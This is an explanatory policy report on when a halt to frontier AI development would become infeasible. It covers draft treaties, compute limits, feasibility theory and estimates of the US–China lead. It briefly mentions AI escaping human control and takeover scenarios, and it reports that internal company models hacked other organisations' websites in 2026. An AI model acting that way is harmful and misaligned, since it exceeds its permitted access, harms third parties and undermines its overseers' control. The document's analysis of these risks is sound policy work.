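# When does it become too late to halt frontier AI? The proposed markers and which have been passed

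## What would a halt on frontier AI stop, and who would have to stop?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A halt would be an enforced stop to that work, though under most proposals people could keep using existing models. Supporters of a halt mostly fear that AI systems far more capable than people would escape human control, or that someone would use them to do catastrophic harm. Some opponents argue that a halt, whatever its merits, is already impossible or will become so after a particular event. Commonly proposed events include Chinese models catching up with American ones, AI companies earning enough to pay for their own research, and AI systems taking over that research. Whether any of these would make a halt impossible depends on what would have to stop and who would have to stop it, and proposals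 differ on both.

### How a frontier model is made

ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models. Such a model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds to any input. A training program sets these numbers automatically. It gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text in a stage called pre-training. Then, in post-training, developers train the model further on narrower material, for example by rewarding it when it solves a programming problem.

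Once training ends, the company runs the model to answer questions, write code and do other tasks for users, which is called inference. The most detailed proposal for a halt would stop large training runs but allow most inference.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. The total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Better data and algorithms can partly substitute for extra chips. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The transformer, the network design used in language models, alone cut the requirement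 about sevenfold. Few people can make such advances. Scher and colleagues use the contributor lists of published models to estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 research staff, and they repeat a common belief that only some hundreds of these are critical.

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models in the United States. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an American lead of around seven months. The chip supply chain extends to other countries. NVIDIA, an American firm, designs most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A halt would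 therefore at first have to bind a fairly small number of companies in two countries, and it would need cooperation from several other governments.

### Halts, pauses and pacing

A pause is a halt with a planned or expected end. The best-known request for one came in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked AI labs to stop for at least six months. Pacing is milder, because models keep improving but more slowly. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes remarks from early 2026 about each approach. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, firmly backed trying to slow development, provided that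 other countries did the same.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Companies could keep training better models in the data centres they already have.

Hassabis and Amodei both made their support conditional on others stopping too. If one company stops alone, its competitors carry on, and a country that stops alone gains a delay about as long as its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months after an American halt. A joint American and Chinese halt with no enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years, until the next closest developer reached the same point. These figures are rough, and nobody knows how far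 the present frontier is from the systems a halt is meant to prevent.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, nonetheless think it could be useful for the United States to halt first. It could use the time its lead gives it to negotiate, and the sacrifice would be evidence to other governments that it took the danger seriously. They do not expect such a halt to last unless other countries join it.

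### What the proposals would forbid and allow

The fullest blueprint is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, is likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods, and they wrote the draft to prevent that for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and would press every other country to join. The central rules depend on training compute:

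| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned compute in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only techniques on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
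| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of older models | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below what developers had already used. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded it, DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of three. Their owners could keep running them, partly because many can already be downloaded by anyone and no government could recall them. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities rather than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, so they set the limit low to leave a margin for error. That margin has probably shrunk. If the compute needed for a given result has kept falling threefold each year since August 2025, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in December 2026 achieves roughly what a 4×10²⁴ FLOP run achieved then, so governments that adopted the draft today would have a reason to lower the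 limit.

A cap on compute is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would therefore have to be in a declared, monitored site, whatever method inspectors used to check it. The threshold is low enough that someone with a small hidden cluster could do modest training but would struggle to reach the forbidden range. At an optimistic but realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Large sites need constant monitoring because, at the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

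Even perfectly enforced compute limits would not stop progress, as Finke agrees, because better algorithms and data would keep letting each permitted run achieve more. At the historical rate of improvement, a run of 10²² FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ after little more than four years. The draft therefore also restricts research on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across scattered machines, and the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it unavoidable here. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modelling.

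Most people who use AI would notice little at first, because companies could keep running their existing models. This permission is based on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. If that changed, governments would have to police inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect would require more invasive measures.

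Other proposals specify what to prevent but not how. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

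Taken literally, the statement would leave companies free to build anything short of superintelligence. Nobody knows which training run would cross that line, so a ban that governments could enforce needs a stopping point some way before it. Scher and colleagues propose their treaty as one way to set that point. Someone who thinks a safe stopping point lies further on can therefore sign the statement and still oppose halting all more capable general-purpose AI.

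The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors set out these terms in a one-page summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

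The bill's sponsors define superintelligence much more broadly than the Future of Life Institute, which defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill would cover any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so depending on how its officials interpreted the definition, the bill could remove models that people use now, whereas the draft treaty would let those models stay.

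The bill would also, at first, halt work in only one country. It would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but it could not make a Chinese company stop. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

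### How a halt would end

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the halt might be justified after several years of demonstrated success in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse would have to be in place. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could still act against it if it then began building superintelligence.

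Governments have little experience writing such conditions. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examined earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions dealt mainly with countries that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the member countries could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw on four months' notice. The notice period is four months because the fastest build of a frontier data centre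 so far took about that long, and members would want time to respond if a country outside the agreement started one.

Finke's terms should be easier to accept than the other design's, because a government gives up less when it signs a treaty it can leave quickly. But they also give the remaining members less warning when someone leaves. Finke acknowledges that with a fixed expiry date, developers who expect the halt to lapse can spend its final stretch preparing to race.

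### The Off Switch

All of this assumes that governments have decided to halt. Barnett and Scher distinguish that decision from the ability to carry it out, which they call an Off Switch. It consists of the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments judge it necessary. With it, officials would know where the large chip clusters were, have the legal power to close them, and have agreed in advance who gives the order. Governments could build it without committing to use it. They could use it for an emergency response to one runaway system, a pause of months or years, or a moratorium lasting decades.

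Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, but they argue that people who doubt the danger of extinction should also want the Off Switch, because it would help against terrorists and other malicious users. They concede that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, and suggest that having several countries control it could limit that risk.

The political will for a halt could appear suddenly, for instance after an accident, but the machinery to carry one out would take time to build. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days after it takes effect just to find their large chip clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. A government that waited for the political will before building the machinery might decide to halt and then be unable to for many months, while the technology kept spreading. Barnett and Scher leave open how far AI capabilities could spread before an Off Switch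 would no longer work.

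## What does it mean to say that a halt has become infeasible?

An Off Switch would be useless if a halt were already out of reach. People who say it is out of reach can mean at least four things. Some mean that AI would keep advancing even if every government tried to stop it. Some mean that a halt would do too much harm, for example by setting off a recession. Others mean that governments could halt AI without that much harm but never will. And some mean only that one country or company cannot bring about a halt alone.

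Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. Figures on AI investment may show that a halt would be expensive, but they do not show that a government willing to accept the expense would fail. The claims also call for different responses. If a halt is impossible, governments should put their effort elsewhere. If it is merely expensive, they have to weigh the expense against the danger. If nobody wants it, campaigners can try to change minds. If nobody can do it alone, diplomats can negotiate.

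### Feasible if you try

In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of philosophical work on what makes political proposals feasible, Southwood rejects the view that a proposal is feasible only if people can achieve it without undue cost. People normally stop considering an option once they judge it infeasible, but a very costly option can still be the best one if the alternatives cost even more or cannot be achieved. Supporters of a halt to AI believe it is such an option. An opponent who calls a halt infeasible because of its cost has therefore assumed that the danger is smaller than the cost, which is the point in dispute.

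*Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) argues that an act is feasible if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success on trying, a view philosophers call the conditional account. On this view, an act can be feasible even if it is unlikely to happen. A lazy father will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game, but going is feasible because he would get there if he tried. Successful brain surgery is infeasible for someone with no medical training, who would almost certainly fail, though success by sheer luck is logically possible.

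On the conditional account, a halt is feasible if the governments concerned would probably succeed in a serious and sustained attempt, however unlikely they are to make one. To succeed, they would have to find the large chip clusters, get companies to obey and keep the halt in place for as long as they needed it.

"Probably" leaves room for degrees. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, use one test for whether an outcome is feasible at all and another for comparing how feasible different outcomes are. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, later wrote the two tests as formulas. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an action A available for which

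P(O | A) > 0,

that is, if the outcome has any chance at all given the action. Only hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, can make an outcome fail this test. The degree of feasibility is

P(O | best A),

the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action that gives it the best chance. Soft constraints such as economic conditions, institutions and culture lower this probability without reducing it to zero.

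A halt easily passes the yes-or-no test, because no law of nature requires anyone to train a larger model. Most serious political proposals pass it, which is why Lawford-Smith thinks the question of degree is more useful. Someone who says that a halt has become infeasible therefore nearly always means that its probability of success has fallen too low. Where to set the threshold is a further judgement. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes for simplicity that an act needs at least a 50 per cent chance of success to count as feasible, but does not insist on the figure. For a halt, the acceptable odds depend heavily on what a failed attempt would do. If failure merely delayed dangerous AI by a year, a halt might be worth attempting at far worse odds than if failure gave the lead to a less careful developer.

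Whether a halt is feasible also depends on the date, since what is infeasible at one time may be feasible at another. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) illustrates this with Lawford-Smith's example of a person who speaks no Portuguese. They cannot hold a conversation in it today, but they can enrol in a class and so may be able to hold one next year. Similarly, a government with no record of where its AI chips are could not enforce a halt this month, but it might be able to in a year if it began keeping records now.

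### Can unwillingness make a halt infeasible?

On the conditional account, an act is not infeasible just because the agent is unwilling to do it. A president therefore cannot show that a halt is infeasible by saying that the administration would never agree to one, because refusing is the administration's choice.

Other people's reluctance does count against feasibility. Lawford-Smith gives the example of North Koreans who want to emigrate. Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving, so their emigration is highly feasible for him. It is not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Kim would have to act first and almost certainly will not. By the same reasoning, China's refusal would make a worldwide halt less feasible for the United States, and an American refusal would make it less feasible for China. Each government could truthfully say that the other stood in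 its way, even if both could carry out a halt if both chose to.

Unwillingness sometimes looks more like inability. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps would succeed in saving someone if he tried, but has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot bring himself to enter the water. Stemplowska suggests that an agent is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get them to act, and unable if none would. For example, someone about to collapse from exhaustion is unable to stay awake, because no reward would keep them awake.

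By Stemplowska's test, most governments and companies that now reject a halt would count as unwilling. Hassabis and Amodei have named an incentive that would move them, namely their competitors stopping or slowing down too. But the test is easy to pass, because nobody has to be able to offer the incentive. A government that would agree to a halt only after an AI disaster had killed a million people passes, even though its halt would come too late to prevent that disaster.

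Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that people use the word "feasible" for several purposes and that no one definition serves them all. Someone deciding whom to blame for failing to act can reasonably ask what would have happened if those people had tried, but someone deciding where to put money and effort also needs to ask whether people will try. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish the death penalty and know that voters care more about its expense than about human dignity. The activists may blame the voters for this, but they would be foolish to ignore it when planning their campaign.

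A donor thinking of funding a campaign for a halt is in the same position, and needs to multiply two probabilities:

P(halt succeeds) = P(governments try) × P(success if they try).

Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will try to halt frontier AI, and a 60 per cent chance that a halt would work if they tried. Another adviser puts these chances at 60 and 10 per cent. Both arrive at a 6 per cent chance of a successful halt, but the first should recommend spending on persuasion, and the second on ways to detect hidden data centres. An event that makes governments less interested in a halt lowers only the chance that they will try one. It gives no reason to think that a halt would fail if they changed their minds.

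### When many states have to act

The conditional account works best for a single agent that can try to do something. A worldwide halt requires many states to act, and they may not be able to try collectively. Stemplowska points out that if everyone on Earth tried to touch their own nose next Tuesday, nearly all would succeed. On the simple conditional account, this is therefore highly feasible, and just as feasible for 3 billion people as for three. That seems wrong, because nobody could get 3 billion people to do it.

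Lawford-Smith responds by counting only individuals, and groups that have a way to make decisions together. A fruit-pickers' union can harvest a vineyard, but scattered people who have never agreed to cooperate cannot, even if there are enough of them. For the same reason, Lawford-Smith does not call global carbon neutrality feasible merely because every country could take steps that would add up to it. Southwood worries that such a rule sets aside some of the most important political questions, those about whether a divided group could unite. The United States and China have no joint body that could order a halt today, and much of the disagreement is about whether they could create one.

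Brennan and Southwood warn that the meaning of "we" may shift in the middle of an argument. "We could stop AI if we wanted to" is plausible if "we" means all of humanity, but a speaker addressing the US Congress cannot conclude from this that Congress could stop it.

Suppose a halt survives only if every party complies, and each party complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all n parties comply is then 0.95ⁿ, which falls as n grows.

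| Parties | Probability that all comply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.36 |

For a halt with 20 parties to have the same chance of success as one with two, each party would have to comply with a probability of about 0.995. A halt may therefore become much harder as more countries gain the ability to build frontier models, even if no country becomes less trustworthy.

Both assumptions are too simple. Governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. In the extreme case where all comply or all cheat together, the probability of full compliance stays at 0.95 however many parties there are. A halt can also survive some cheating. If the other parties detected and stopped four out of five violations in time, the chance that each party wrecked the halt would drop from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. With 20 parties, the halt would then hold with probability 0.82 instead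 of 0.36, so in this example good inspections would offset most of the risk added by the extra parties.

### Five conditions, and the markers said to remove them

A successful halt has to meet five conditions:

- **Reach:** it binds everyone who could otherwise continue.
- **Will:** those who have to impose it choose to do so.
- **Checking:** they can detect cheating.
- **Cost:** they can bear the losses for as long as the halt lasts.
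- **Time:** it takes effect before the AI it is meant to prevent.

A marker is an observable event or level that supposedly shows a halt is no longer achievable. Each commonly proposed marker mainly threatens one condition.

| Proposed marker | Condition | Why a halt would supposedly fail |
|---|---|---|
| China matches American models | Reach | An American halt would no longer hold back the frontier |
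| AI companies live off their own revenue | Will | Investors could not stop them by withholding money, and they would have profits to defend politically |
| AI spending holds up the US economy | Cost | Stopping would cause a recession |
| AI does AI research | Time | Models would improve faster than governments could negotiate |
| Powerful models are freely downloadable | Reach | No government could recall the copies or stop people from altering them |
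| Chips spread too widely to track | Checking | Inspectors could not rule out secret training |
| Armed forces depend on AI | Will | Governments would refuse to limit something they considered vital to defence |

Some markers could weaken more than one condition. If AI systems did most AI research, for instance, there would be less time for a halt, and compliance would be harder to check because a small group might be able to make progress in secret. Governments can also make up for a weak condition by strengthening another. If inspectors might miss small clusters, a treaty can set its compute limit lower to leave a margin. If a halt would ruin investors, governments can compensate them.

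Two of the markers, unlike the rest, concern political will. If companies grow rich enough to block legislation, or generals insist on better models, governments become less likely to attempt a halt, but neither development shows that an attempt would fail.

### How technologies become hard to stop

Most of these markers depend on the idea that a technology gets harder to control as it grows. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic statement in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses have adapted to it that change is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples is a British royal commission that thought, when cars were new, that the worst problem they caused was the dust they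 threw up from untarred roads.

Because people cannot foresee every harm, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that would be easy to correct later, rather than giving up on control. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch follows the same advice because it would make it easier to change course later.

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of electric power, explained where the resistance comes from. A large technological system includes companies, specialised engineers, university courses, investors and laws as well as machines, and all of them come to depend on the system continuing. In the essay *Technological Momentum* (1994), Hughes argued that society shapes young systems more than they shape society, and that the reverse is true of mature systems. After the First World War, for example, the German chemical company BASF had costly plants and skilled staff for making ammonia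 under high pressure, so it looked for other uses for them and went on to make methanol and then petrol from coal.

Frontier AI has many of the features Hughes described, including specialised engineers and enormous data centres that owners want to keep busy. But Hughes chose the word "momentum" partly because momentum can be overcome. American carmakers moved to smaller and cleaner cars under the combined pressure of higher fuel prices after the 1973 oil embargo, foreign competitors taking their customers, and pollution laws passed by Congress.

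The economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become entrenched even if it is no better than its rival. His 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* describes two technologies, A and B, and customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, perhaps because it improves with experience or because there are more people to share it with.

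Suppose that customers get 10 units of benefit from the technology they prefer and 7 from the other, plus 1 unit for each earlier customer who chose the same one. (These numbers are only an illustration. Arthur's model is more general.) The process then runs as follows:

1. At first everyone follows their own taste. A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses.
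2. If A gets four customers ahead, its larger following is worth 4 extra units to the next customer. That outweighs the 3 units by which a B-lover prefers B, so B-lovers now choose A as well.
3. From then on everyone chooses A. Its lead grows with each arrival and B never gets another customer. The same would happen in reverse if B got four ahead.

One of the technologies is certain to reach a lead of four eventually, which takes 16 customers on average with these numbers. Chance decides which technology wins, even if nobody makes a mistake.

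The model also shows how large a subsidy it would take to undo the result. When A's lead is four, slightly more than 1 unit would persuade the next B-lover to choose B. When the lead is 50, it would take slightly more than 47. Customers' behaviour changes abruptly at a lead of four, but the cost of reversing it rises steadily, by one unit per customer. A's victory would look sudden and permanent to someone watching only what customers buy, but a government could still reverse it, at a price that rises the longer it waits.

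In Arthur's model, customers choose separately and nobody can forbid A, but a government can forbid a technology. Under a design like that of Scher and colleagues, users would also lose less from a halt than from switching to a rival technology, because they would give up only improvements they had not yet received. Companies and investors who had paid for data centres in the expectation of better models would lose the most. This supports the claim that a halt becomes more expensive with delay much more strongly than the claim that it becomes impossible.

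### A cliff or a slope?

Even if halting becomes harder gradually, there may be a last moment when an attempt could still succeed. Brennan and Southwood discuss an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Adams promises to meet Brown at 6 p.m. but goes to a 5 p.m. film at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. His last chance to keep the promise passes at 4:55 p.m. Nothing noticeable happens at that moment, and Brown will not learn of the problem for more than an hour.

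Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that people forecasting an AI takeover should look for the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Forecasters usually look for a dramatic event instead, such as the release of a system far more capable than humans. The point of no return could come years before any visible takeover.

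Kokotajlo sketched several ways in which this might happen. A company might be about to release a dangerous system that others could soon copy and that nobody knew how to make safe. More limited AI systems might spread through the economy and speed up progress, while commercial and political pressure prevented a change of course. Or AI persuasion tools might split the public into hostile camps that could no longer discuss the danger seriously. Many people who say that AI has become too important to stop have something close to the second scenario in mind.

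The point of no return differs somewhat from the moment when a halt becomes infeasible. Governments might lose the ability to impose a halt while researchers could still reduce the danger by finding ways to make advanced AI safe. Kokotajlo was also writing specifically about people trying to reduce AI risk, and a small group of researchers could lose its influence long before the American and Chinese governments lost theirs.

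The date depends on preparation too. With a faster car, Adams could have left after 4.55. If governments needed a year to negotiate a halt and another 120 days to find and secure their large chip clusters, they would have to start at least 16 months before anyone could build the AI they wanted to prevent. If a treaty were already drafted and the clusters registered, they might need only weeks. The people trying to avoid a point of no return therefore have some control over when it comes, so nobody can determine its date from the state of AI alone.

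Kokotajlo evidently does not think that the point of infeasibility has passed. He is one of six authors of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this plan "a recommendation, not a prediction" but considers it plausible enough to aim for. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors also believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether and can only slow it down until the world is ready. Anyone who says that it is too late to stop AI should specify how long a stop they mean, because the answer may be different for one year, ten years and forever.

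### What a good marker would tell us

Nobody could ever check a marker like "Once AI is everywhere, nobody will be able to stop it." A useful marker has to pass four tests.

A proposed marker needs a **stated mechanism**, an account of how the event would cause a halt to fail. This account should identify which condition for a feasible halt the event removes, and for whom. For example, "China has caught up" is incomplete without an explanation of why a halt that included China would also fail.

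A marker needs a **measurable level**. Chips are already spread across many countries, so without a set level, people could say that "chips have spread too widely" at any time or never. Inspectors could in principle establish that they cannot account for a tenth of the world's AI chips. The level should also follow from the way the marker would make a halt infeasible, so a tenth would matter only if that many missing chips were enough to train a forbidden model.

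A claim that a halt has become infeasible needs a date, either when the event happened or when the speaker expects it. Without one, a person can announce every year that the last chance has just passed. A date also lets readers check whether governments later did something the marker was supposed to rule out.

Finally, a claim that a halt has become infeasible needs to cover **whether the change can be reversed**, who could reverse it and what that would take. Published model weights cannot be recalled, although the models grow outdated. A company's revenue can collapse within a year. Military dependence may take a decade to undo, and a lost lead may be regained. If a marker can be reversed, passing it means that a halt has become harder for now, and it is then useful to ask how difficult it would be to go back.

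## Is a halt out of reach once China matches the American frontier?

Lead time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. People who think that Chinese parity would put a halt out of reach usually argue from lead time, in four steps:

1. If the United States stops and China does not, each month of the halt costs the United States a month of its lead.
2. The United States can therefore stop for about as long as its lead lasts without falling behind.
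3. Once the lead is zero, stopping at all means falling behind.
4. No American government will accept falling behind China in AI.

They conclude that no American government will halt frontier AI once China has drawn level.

All four steps concern an American halt that China does not join. If China stopped too, the United States would keep whatever lead it had, so showing that a joint halt is out of reach would take a separate argument. The first step also assumes that Chinese companies would keep improving at the same speed without new American models to learn from, which is doubtful.

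### A lead as time to spend on safety

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for an American lead over China in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview with Jordan Schneider. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the United States. He called this "a very bad dilemma where there are no options".

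Amodei's example uses only a quarter of the lead, which is less than two months if the lead is seven months. Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate for an American halt assumes that the United States uses its whole lead. Six months might be enough to repair a known fault or open negotiations, but their draft treaty could last for decades.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) recommends measures that could give the United States a 12-to-24-month lead. It warns that in a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the restrictions it recommends, so its account of the race needs checking against other people's measurements.

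The lead also belongs to the United States as a whole, and its companies still compete with one another. Amodei answers that Congress can bind all of them with one law, whereas nobody can bind both the United States and China that way.

So far American companies have made little use of their lead to proceed more cautiously. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' websites. Both paused training on their new models but had largely restarted by September, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In June Anthropic had called for leading developers to slow down or pause together, and five days later it released a more capable model, Fable 5. A longer lead would make a long American halt less risky, but would not ensure that one happened.

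### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most useful measurements convert test scores into months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on it in December 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April 2025, so on this comparison DeepSeek was between seven and eight months behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

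The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them private. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

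CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a somewhat smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as an American model from the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, lagged closed models in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

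Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the race was even. K3 came first in a ranking of how well models build the visible parts of websites. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed it behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June, so people put the gap at weeks.

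Other results for the same model were much weaker. K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose to publish, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

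Several widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent.

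| Source of the estimate | Models compared | Chinese or open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, reported by Clark | Open and closed models' hacking skills, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | Best American and Chinese, April 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
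| China Daily | Best American and Chinese, October 2026 | Around 3 per cent |

China still trailed the United States in mid-2026 on measures that express the gap in months. Measures that express it as a percentage suggest near-parity, but they do not show how long the United States could stop before China caught up.

### Why the estimates differ

The percentage gap between two models depends on how hard the test is. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, they scored 98.6 and 100 per cent on a school mathematics competition, which was too easy to separate them. On a task that involved rewriting software in a different programming language, they scored 41.7 and 78 per cent.

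The programming test was also private. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on published questions, which raises scores more than it improves performance elsewhere. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but four to six on public ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI found a gap of eight months.

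Release dates also distort the measured gap. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that is four months behind the frontier, and no Chinese developer releases anything better for the next six months. By then the best Chinese model is ten months behind. The gap will therefore look much smaller just after a big Chinese release than just before one. Companies also hold models back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a comparison of publicly available models would miss it. A halt would stop work inside the laboratories, where the gap may be wider or narrower than the public one.

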